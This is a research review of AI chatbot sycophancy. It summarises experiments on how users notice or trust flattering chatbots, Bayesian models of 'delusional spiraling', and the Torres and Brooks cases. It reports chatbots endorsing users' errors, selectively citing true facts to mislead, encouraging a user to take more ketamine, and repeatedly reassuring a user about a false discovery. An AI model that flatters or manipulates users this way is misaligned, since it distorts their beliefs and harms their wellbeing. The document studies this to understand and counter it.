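People who lack the knowledge to test a chatbot may notice very little of its flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two short programs with a chatbot's help. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted the quality of wines. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each.

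Every student used two chatbots, one for each program, and both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model checked each message for misconceptions, such as a wrong idea about why the program performed badly. One chatbot endorsed these misconceptions and the other corrected them. When a student had no misconception, the researchers wanted the two chatbots to behave alike.

With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice, and ended up with significantly worse programs. Yet 71% of them said they noticed no difference between the chatbots, and on average the students rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

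With so few participants, the share of similar students who would miss the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%, and the study could have failed to detect a moderate difference in ratings. The difference was hard to notice because Bo and colleagues varied whether the chatbot agreed with mistakes but kept its tone similar, so even the correcting chatbot might call something a great idea before explaining what was wrong with it. Students could recognise the sycophantic chatbot only if they knew which of their own beliefs were false, and they were using a chatbot because they didn't know that.

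The students had some feedback because the programs displayed their accuracy. But a poor score could have several causes, including the student's own errors and the difficulty of the problem. The startup founder on Reddit was in a much better position to notice flattery because the founder had chosen ideas already known to be weak.

### Evidence that users turn away from flattery

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) provides the clearest sign of spontaneous distrust. In its experiment, 100 people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, they gave a first answer and then a final one, with an AI available in between. They had to use the AI on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half had ordinary ChatGPT, and the other half had a version instructed to agree with them.

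In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people consulted the AI and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

Whether people follow an AI that always agrees with them is an odd measure, though. If someone guesses May and the AI says May, a final answer of May counts as following the advice, even though the advice changed nothing. People who consulted the AI had little reason to change an answer it had just confirmed, so the drop from 47 to 29 probably reflects people who stopped consulting it. Stopping is sensible when the AI only repeats your own guess, but it is different from discounting what the AI says.

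Half of each group saw the right answer after each question. Among users of the sycophantic AI, self-reported trust fell significantly in those who saw the answers and did not change detectably in those who didn't. With only about 25 people in each half, this difference could easily be due to chance. The two halves also differed less in behaviour than in reported trust. Of the 29 people who followed the sycophantic AI throughout, 13 had seen the right answers and 16 had not.

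Of those 16 people, 15 said that the AI's responses were neither reliable nor accurate, even though they hadn't learned any of the correct answers, and 12 explained that it tended to agree with them. They had noticed the sycophancy and thought less of the AI because of it. It is unknown whether the AI's agreement also made them surer of their guesses.

The sycophancy was unusually easy to notice. Carro says that the AI's agreement was highly exaggerated, and participants had to enter a prompt inviting it to consider their beliefs. Many blamed the prompt or the customised version. In the sycophantic group, 38% said they would continue using language models under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They had learned to distrust this chatbot, but they might not be any more careful with the one they use at home. Carro also excluded 70 of the original 170 participants, some because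 the customised AI had malfunctioned and prioritised accuracy over agreement.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) found that praise can make a chatbot's agreement look fake. In the study, 224 people discussed driverless cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked what the participant thought. It then either came round to the participant's opinion or continued to present both sides, and it either gave compliments or kept a neutral tone. The table shows how authentic participants found the chatbot, from 1 to 7. A low score meant they thought it seemed insincere or was pretending to please them.

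| Tone | Came round to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed least authentic when it both complimented people and agreed with them. When its tone was neutral, however, it seemed more authentic if it agreed than if it took a balanced view. People who judge sincerity by tone would therefore be suspicious of a chatbot that gushes, but could be too trusting of one that calmly tells them they are right. This fits Harlan Stewart's worry that more skilful flattery would be harder to detect.

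The effect on trust was indirect. Participants who found the chatbot inauthentic tended to trust it less. But agreement made people less irritated and defensive, compliments made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, and both reactions were associated with greater trust. Sun and Wang therefore show that flattery can arouse suspicion, but not that people trusted the most flattering chatbot least overall.

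They found no overall change in participants' opinions of driverless cars either. The chatbot could still have influenced participants, because one that agrees with everyone would make supporters keener and sceptics more doubtful, and these shifts would largely cancel out in the average.

### Evidence that users trust flattery more

In much larger experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic AI more. Their best-known figure is that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this appears to be a difference of 49 percentage points.

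The figure combines three sets of messages. In general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The paper's chart shows that this means percentage points, so the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, not the 58% or so that a relative increase would give. The second set consisted of Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human rate there was zero by design, so a relative increase can't be calculated, and the models cleared 51% of the posters. The third set described harmful or dishonest actions, and the models endorsed 47% of them. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

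The rates for the first and third sets also leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. In the set of general advice, a typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of 3,027 replies, and the 87% is based only on such replies.

The experiments involved 2,405 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them at fault, then read an AI's reply that either cleared them or agreed with the Reddit users. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

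After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues note that participants called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" and the like about as often as others described the critical one that way. Many people evidently thought the AI was being impartial when it told them they were right.

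In a further experiment, 801 people read replies written by an AI, but half believed that a person had written them. Those who knew that the replies came from an AI trusted them less and rated their quality lower. But sycophantic replies made both groups feel more in the right and less inclined to make amends, and the effects were about equally large in each group.

This is strong evidence that people can distrust an AI and still be influenced by it, but the participants distrusted AI in general. Somebody who distrusts a reply because it flatters them might react differently. In the same experiment, the sycophantic reply influenced participants more if they considered the adviser objective. That could mean that doubting an adviser's objectivity protects people, or that people who already agreed with the reply found the adviser more objective.

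The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared flattery with blame. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants may have trusted the sycophantic AI more because they liked its support or because they resented the other AI's criticism. Much of the difference in participants' views may also have come from the critical AI persuading them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 participants. A single conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

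Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include an ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. They also created three other versions of it. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. They told a mildly sycophantic version to be supportive and disagree only gently, and a strongly sycophantic version to agree even at the expense of the facts.

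They first tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one with 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26.

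The ratings don't show that people prefer an inaccurate AI. Participants never saw the accuracy tests, and the policy questions had no agreed answers that could have revealed which version was more reliable. They saw only that one chatbot disagreed more readily. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed both how much the chatbot agreed and how warmly it spoke, so either could explain the ratings.

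Participants rated the two sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one, perhaps partly because the ordinary version was already very flattering about people's work. When a simulated user said "I really like" a poem, an argument or a piece of maths, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that showed a difference. The figure was 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version and 65.2% for the objective one.

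Participants' opinions changed in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but this difference became less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they tested.

In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one complaining to a property manager about noise. They then asked one of the four versions for feedback and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the other groups. Final quality was similar in every group, though the emails may have been too simple to show the value of criticism.

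Naveed and Fain cite research on politics by Rathje and colleagues as evidence that people can trust and prefer sycophantic AI while it makes their opinions more extreme and more certain. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in that research, which covered four polarised issues. Only models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or to push back shifted attitudes, and only sometimes.

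### Why the results conflict

The experiments put people in very different situations.

| Study | Task | Alternative to the sycophantic AI | What could reveal the sycophancy | How users rated the sycophantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Factual questions | Ordinary ChatGPT | Exaggerated agreement, plus correct answers for half the users | Trust fell |
| Sun and Wang | Views on driverless cars | An AI that presented both sides | Compliments combined with a change of position | Less authentic if complimentary |
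| Bo and colleagues | Debugging programs | An AI that corrected mistakes | Scores that were hard to interpret | About the same |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | An AI that blamed the user | Little or nothing | More trustworthy |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions | An AI that judged independently | Little or nothing | More respectful and satisfying |

How users respond to flattery depends largely on what they want from the conversation. Someone who asks when Napoleon died wants the correct date, not their own guess repeated, but a person describing a quarrel with a friend may want comfort as well as a fair verdict, and a sycophantic AI can provide comfort. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. Participants rated the sycophantic AI higher for validation (*d* = 0.73) and emotional support (*d* = 0.54),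 but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives (*d* = 0.07).

A single rating of trust or quality can therefore combine opinions about an AI's kindness and its knowledge. Users might rate a flattering AI higher because it is kinder, without believing that it knows more. However, the participants did not rate the flattering AI's information lower than the neutral AI's, as they might have if they had realised that the flattering AI favoured their side while the neutral one presented several sides.

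Whether users can see the chatbot's errors also matters. In these experiments, only the factual questions had answers that users could learn at once. The students who debugged programs fell in between because they got feedback but could not trace it to the chatbot. An author asking about a chapter is usually closer to the person asking about a quarrel than to the person asking about Napoleon, because the author cannot quickly check the chatbot's answer.

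People seem to prefer ordinary flattery to criticism but dislike exaggerated flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as leading products with one told to make people feel confident in whatever they were leaning towards. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they suggest that companies would gain little by making chatbots more flattering than they already are.

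No experiment has varied the task, the visibility of errors and the strength of flattery together, so this explanation is partly guesswork. A useful test would use one chatbot and one task with correct answers, and vary how soon users learned those answers and how heavily the chatbot flattered them.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

A single conversation gives users little chance to learn. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about subjects like relationships, careers and personal habits. The neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side, so the researchers could separate the effects of agreement from those of criticism.

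Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it, which is not what we would expect if people gradually tired of flattery. The feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral version, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. Users of the sycophantic AI also found their conversations more helpful, felt better after them, and said they were more likely to act on the advice, though these other ratings stayed level or slipped slightly over the same period.

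At the end, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them, and the researchers report that these ratings matched the intended styles. So people could apparently tell that the sycophantic AI was validating them, and they still found it helpful.

The study did not measure whether users discounted the AI's advice. That would have required knowing how good each piece of advice was, or how far it changed people's estimates of something with a known answer. A user could feel understood by an AI and still privately ignore its opinion. The closest measure was users' intention to act on the advice, which stayed higher with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. This is evidence against users spontaneously discounting the advice by a large amount, but they may have been more willing to act because the sycophantic AI recommended what they already wanted to do.

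Two results suggest that the sycophantic AI had limited influence on users' beliefs. People who used it were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. They also rated themselves no more favourably against the average person, as they might have if they had believed the AI's validation.

The sycophantic AI did change whom people wanted to consult. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. Feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful statistically accounted for much of this difference, but greater certainty did not. The change is unwelcome for someone learning to judge an AI's praise, because friends and family are among the few sources of a second opinion.

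Some people choose a sycophantic AI knowing that its advice is less objective. In another of the experiments, 500 participants tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, and they tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

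### Sycophantic advice that moved people away from their first choice

An AI can be sycophantic and still change its user's mind for the better, so its tone may not show how its advice affects the user. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

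The default opening message included the participant's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported that leaning. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given argument when it favoured the participant's side than when it favoured the other side, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

To measure influence, the researchers compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions on the same decision. Without a chatbot, those choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap to about 0.81. Talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user in 77% of the considerations it raised, left the gap almost unchanged at about 1.00.

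Mildly sycophantic replies can still be useful. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards taking on a large number of paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could increase their earnings, but it also warned that repetitive tasks tend to feel longer than people expect. The participant had probably thought about the money already, so the warning was the more valuable part of the reply, even if it was shorter.

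Conlon and Schwardmann offer this as one explanation. Another is that a little validation makes people more willing to listen to the objections. A third is that participants may have discounted the chatbot's enthusiasm, as an employer discounts excellent marks from a school that gives them to everybody. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

Several of their results suggest that participants did not come close to fully discounting the flattery. Participants became more certain of their choices after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot than after talto the ordinary one, even though it reduced their errors less on questions with correct answers. People who correctly allowed for its bias should have gained less confidence from it. The more sycophantic chatbot also influenced their choices less, but this result is harder to interpret. It could mean that the flattery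 worked, but a chatbot that raises fewer objections also gives users less to learn from, however well they discount its support.

Awareness of sycophancy made no detectable difference to how participants responded to the advice. After the tasks, they said which drawbacks of AI worried them. Those who named sycophancy or flattery had responded much as everyone else did. Cheng and colleagues similarly found in their experiment that people who trusted the adviser less were influenced by it just as much.

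Participants showed little sign of learning during the experiment either, as the chatbot's effect was about the same in the first five tasks as in the last five. Those who used AI at least weekly did move further from their initial leanings than the others, perhaps because experience had taught them to ignore the support and attend to the objections. But they also found the chatbot considerably more useful, so they may just have taken more notice of everything in its replies.

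About a tenth of the 249 experts in the accompanying survey expected users to move further away from their leanings as the chatbot became more sycophantic. The opposite happened, so participants were not reacting against obvious flattery. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of the chatbot's effect, and flattering language was the weakest. Users who learn to ignore words like "brilliant" may therefore still be misled when a chatbot leaves out objections. Many of Enke's participants similarly forgot about the numbers they could not see.

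These decisions, such as investing a few dollars or estimating a tax bill, also gave people little reason to feel proud or ashamed. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on choices that involve someone's ego or identity. An author who asks whether a novel is ready for publishers has much more at stake, and hoping that it is could make the chatbot's few objections harder to accept.

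## Why even an ideal learner can be misled by a sycophantic AI

People in these experiments may have missed or accepted flattery because they were in a hurry, hoped for good news or were bad at judging probabilities. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and three colleagues, simulates a user who has none of these weaknesses and revises every belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires. A sycophantic bot can still leave her almost certain of something false. Telling her that the bot may be sycophantic makes this much rarer but does not prevent it.

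### The simulated conversation

The user wants to know whether a claim is true. Chandra and colleagues use the example of vaccine safety, and in this example the vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of such rounds.
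2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence, like two of the day's headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
3. The bot reports one headline. With probability π, it replies sycophantically, giving whichever report most strongly supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it replies impartially, picking one of the two headlines at random and reporting it truthfully.
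4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The user starts at even odds, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. They chose the settings somewhat arbitrarily, but say that other settings change the overall rates but not the pattern.

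A naive user assumes that the bot is always impartial, so she gives each alarming report a likelihood ratio of 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5. One such report raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, and a second raises it to 69%. She passes 99% after hearing 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones. With an honest bot, this takes a long run of bad luck and happens in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. With a bot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half. Her first opinion is a coin toss, and the bot's support for it makes her more likely to state it again.

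Even a bot that was sycophantic in a tenth of its replies misled the naive user significantly more often than an honest one did. False information was only part of the cause. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up random evidence, regardless of what the user had said. It misled some users, but always fewer than a sycophantic bot with the same π.

A rough calculation from these settings shows how much sycophancy it takes for the false belief to sustain itself. Each reply counts as one step towards the truth or away from it. Once the user is convinced that vaccines are dangerous and says so every time, a sycophantic reply takes her one step away, while an impartial reply takes her 0.2 steps back on average (0.6 − 0.4). The two effects balance when one reply in six is sycophantic. Above that rate, longer conversations tend to strengthen her false belief.

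### A user who expects flattery

The informed user knows how the bot chooses its replies, but not how often it is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each reply she revises her estimate of π together with her belief about vaccines.

Suppose she knew that half the replies were sycophantic. A reply supporting her opinion would then come 80% of the time if she were right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) and 70% if she were wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, so she would give the support much less weight than the naive user does. A reply that contradicted her would keep its full weight, because only an impartial reply can contradict her.

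On average, the informed user learns how sycophantic the bot is. If it flatters her constantly, its replies give her almost no useful information about whether vaccines are safe, so she ends up close to the 50% she started from. Discounting the replies protects her from a false belief but doesn't help her learn the answer.

The ideal learner is misled far less often than the naive user. But when π, the proportion of the time the bot flatters her, is between 0.1 and 0.5, she still becomes 99% sure of a falsehood significantly more often than she would with an honest bot. From 0.6 upwards the rate falls, because she quickly recognises a bot that flatters her most of the time.

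The absolute risk is small. PPC Land, a trade news site, notes that the chart for informed users goes up to only 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Someone who starts at even odds, applies Bayes' rule and has the right assumptions will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99. The informed user doesn't know how sycophantic her bot is (π), but her assumptions are right on average across all the bots she considers possible, so her rate of serious error across them must average about 1% or less. Her errors are more common with moderately sycophantic bots than with honest or highly sycophantic ones.

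Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They also compare the result to Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory illustrated by the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor arranges investigations that point to guilt for all 30 and for 28 of the 70 innocent people. A judge who convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not will convict 58 people, even knowing exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge correctly calculates that each of the 58 has about a 52% chance of being guilty, but still convicts 28 innocent people.

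The limit of about 1% applies only to users with the right assumptions. The naive user also follows Bayes' rule, and her only mistake is assuming that the bot is impartial. Someone who has heard of AI sycophancy but believes their own chatbot is rarely sycophantic would fall between the two.

### Why uneven flattery is harder to catch

An informed user can detect sycophancy by noticing that the bot agrees with her too often. Suppose she keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous. An honest bot will support her in 40% of rounds if they are safe and 60% if they are dangerous. The table, calculated from the simulation's settings, shows how often a sycophantic bot supports her when vaccines are safe.

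| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Bot that can invent evidence | Bot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| One third | 60% | 48% |
| 60% | 76% | 54% |
| 90% | 94% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 64% |

A bot that invents evidence and is sycophantic a third of the time supports her false opinion in 60% of rounds, as often as an honest bot would if the opinion were true. As long as she keeps stating that opinion, she can't tell these two situations apart, however many replies she gets. This is the identification problem again. If the bot is sycophantic 90% of the time, she can detect it, because it agrees with her in 94% of rounds, and an honest bot wouldn't agree that often whatever the truth about vaccines.

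The learner could test the bot by saying that vaccines are safe. If vaccines were in fact dangerous, an honest bot would support this claim in 40% of rounds and the sycophantic bot in 73%. But in the simulation, how often she states an opinion depends on how strongly she believes it, so she runs this test less often as she becomes more convinced that vaccines are dangerous.

Real chatbots may well fall in the hard-to-detect range. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite research by Fanous and others that put sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that models in that research changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. The value of π for a given chatbot depends heavily on what counts as sycophantic. An author whose chatbot objects to one bad plan and praises the next has the same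 difficulty as the informed user.

### Misleading people with true facts

Even if developers stop a chatbot from making things up, it can still support a user's mistaken fears by choosing which facts to report. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that reported only true headlines but, when sycophantic, chose whichever one suited the user. When vaccines are safe, each headline has a 2/5 chance of being alarming, so a bot with two headlines to choose from can truthfully support a frightened user in 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, of rounds. With ten headlines, it could do so in more than 99%.

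Naive users were misled less often by the truthful sycophant than by a bot that could lie, although the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the honest baseline even at 0.1. For informed users, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the lying one. It misled them significantly more often than an honest bot did at a π of 0.2 and above, and the rate kept rising with π.

Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than invented ones. The right-hand column of the table supports this. Even when every reply is sycophantic, the truthful bot supports the user's false opinion in only 64% of rounds. That is close to the 60% she would expect from an honest bot if she were right, so even heavy sycophancy is hard to notice. This depends partly on the bot having just two headlines, since a bot with ten could agree almost every time, which would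 make it easier to catch.

Unlike many of Enke's participants, the informed user always allows for what she has not been shown, and selective truth-telling still sometimes misleads her.

### Examples drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, studies a purer form of selection. A user is trying to work out a rule and gives each possible rule *h* a probability *p*(*h*). She tells the chatbot one guess, drawn in proportion to these probabilities. The chatbot replies with an example *d* that fits the guess, and she takes it for a fair sample of the world.

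The chance that she will see a particular example is the sum, over all her possible guesses, of the chance that she makes the guess times the chance that it yields that example. This is also how often she expected to see the example, *p*(*d*). Bayes' rule changes her belief in *h* to *p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*). Averaged over all the examples she might see, her new belief is

Σ [*p*(*d* | *h*) × *p*(*h*) ÷ *p*(*d*)] × *p*(*d*) = *p*(*h*)

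The *p*(*d*) terms cancel, leaving the belief she started with. The true rule does not appear in the calculation, so on average the conversation cannot bring her closer to it.

Individual users do change their minds. Suppose a user gives rule A a 70% chance and rule B a 30% chance, and a certain type of example makes up 90% of the cases under A and 50% under B. She has a 78% chance of seeing that type, which would raise her belief in A to 81%, and a 22% chance of seeing something else, which would lower it to 32%. Weighted by those chances, her average belief in A is still 70%. If she keeps offering A as her guess, the chatbot will keep supplying examples that fit A, and she will become steadily more confident in A whether or not it is right.

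Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a well-known puzzle. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Most people given such a puzzle think of a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Before the second and third rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them a new sequence.

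Every sequence the researchers specified obeyed the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead users only through its choice of which ones to show. A confirming chatbot might show 8, 10, 12 to someone who guessed "increases by 2", while a disconfirming one might show 2, 8, 14. A third version showed random even numbers, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
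|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. But about seven in ten of them still failed, and their confidence fell sharply, so most of them learned only that their guess was wrong. With the confirming chatbot, even the people who never found the rule became 10.5 points more confident.

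The comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot is the most reliable result. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. But counting all of those dropouts as failures would still leave the random group's discovery rate at about 25%. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots could easily be chance. Batista and Griffiths describe the default and confirming chatbots as statistically equivalent, but for discovery they allowed a gap of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

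The default chatbot may also not have been sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest it may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit. A fifth version, told to validate people enthusiastically but not told which sequences to show, had a discovery rate of 11.8%, no worse than the default. So the compliments do not seem to be what held people back.

Participants saw only two sequences chosen by the chatbot, in a game with little at stake, and had no independent way to check their guesses. Nobody warned them that the examples might be selected. The experiment shows that unsuspecting people can become more confident without gaining knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they would have learned to discount the examples over a longer period.

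### What the models leave out

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user hears about vaccines only from the bot. Adding occasional outside facts might not help a naive user much. If a bot that is always sycophantic has convinced her that vaccines are dangerous, each reply moves her about one step further from the truth, while an independent headline moves her back only 0.2 steps on average. She would need about five headlines to offset each reply.

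A decisive outcome would change her belief much more. One verdict from a source that is right 99% of the time would cut her belief that vaccines are dangerous from just over 99% to about 57%. For an author, a rejection from one busy editor is like the headline, while a detailed report from a respected editor is closer to the verdict.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion using equations from physics. They treat belief as naturally drifting back towards a resting point, and sycophancy as a force pushing it away. That force equals the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's love of flattery. Above a critical strength, belief can settle at either of two extremes, and only strong, genuine outside evidence will dislodge it. They also find that a chatbot that cherry-picks facts is harder to counter than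 one that makes them up. But they assume that an informed user hardly responds to flattery, and a real user would have to learn this.

Ordinary conversations may also be too short for a spiral. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their standard chatbot, though sycophantic, reduced people's errors on questions with correct answers by 0.12 standard deviations. Those conversations averaged only four or five replies, while the simulated naive user needs at least 12 to reach 99%. The chatbot also raised points against the user's view, so it supplied information that the chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' proof never provides.

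An author could have an advantage over the simulated user, who discusses only one claim, because the author can show a chatbot many drafts and apply what they learn from one to the next. But the simulated user knows exactly how often alarming headlines appear when vaccines are safe, and an author doesn't know how many good points a weak chapter usually has, which could make praise harder to discount. Almost every weak chapter has some good points, so a chatbot can praise it by mentioning only those, without saying anything false.

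### Two users who had doubts

Chandra and colleagues sought to explain how long conversations with chatbots had convinced people of outlandish ideas. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases. Two of the best known involve Eugene Torres, an accountant in New York, and Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto. Both men came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but continued to believe it.

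Torres had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before asking it about the theory that reality is a simulation. He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. According to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*, he eventually told it to "stop gassing me up and tell me the truth". It replied that it had broken 12 other people and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this reply sycophantic too. ChatGPT had agreed with Torres's suspicion and turned it into another story about how special he was, much as the simulated bot supports whatever the user says next.

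Brooks's case fits the simulation less well. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, describes how a question about pi led him to believe he had discovered a formula that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in three weeks, and each time it reassured him. The simulated bot would have supported his doubts whenever he voiced them.

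Real chatbots also seem to build on what they have said before. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed about 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. The largest cumulative influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The order of messages can't prove causation, but this pattern would help explain why Brooks's doubts got so little support.

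The cases also cast doubt on how far the simulation's reassuring result about constant flattery applies to real people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed Brooks's conversations and found agreement in 86% of exchanges and flattery in 91%, according to PPC Land. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages to 19 users who reported psychological harm. An ideal informed user would have quickly recognized such chatbots as sycophantic. However, the researchers studied people who had come to harm, which excludes anyone who noticed the flattery early and stopped.

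Brooks did not know at first that chatbots tend to flatter, so he began as a naive user. An ideal reasoner who learned this later would reinterpret every earlier reply, which for Brooks would have meant more than 5,000 exchanges. He was also sleeping and eating too little and using cannabis. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript saw signs of mania, although his therapist did not think he was psychotic. Neither man's case can show that sycophancy would have had the same effect on someone who was rested and healthy.

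Information from outside the conversation ended Brooks's belief. ChatGPT had urged him to alert experts and government agencies, and almost none of them answered. When he asked why, ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. According to Michigan Public (2026), the lack of replies still began to undermine his certainty. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero.

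When the journalists gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from Brooks's conversation and asked them to continue, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had given him a useful second opinion because he described the whole idea in his first message, without the weeks of conversation that had made it seem plausible.

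## What warnings about sycophancy change and what they leave unchanged

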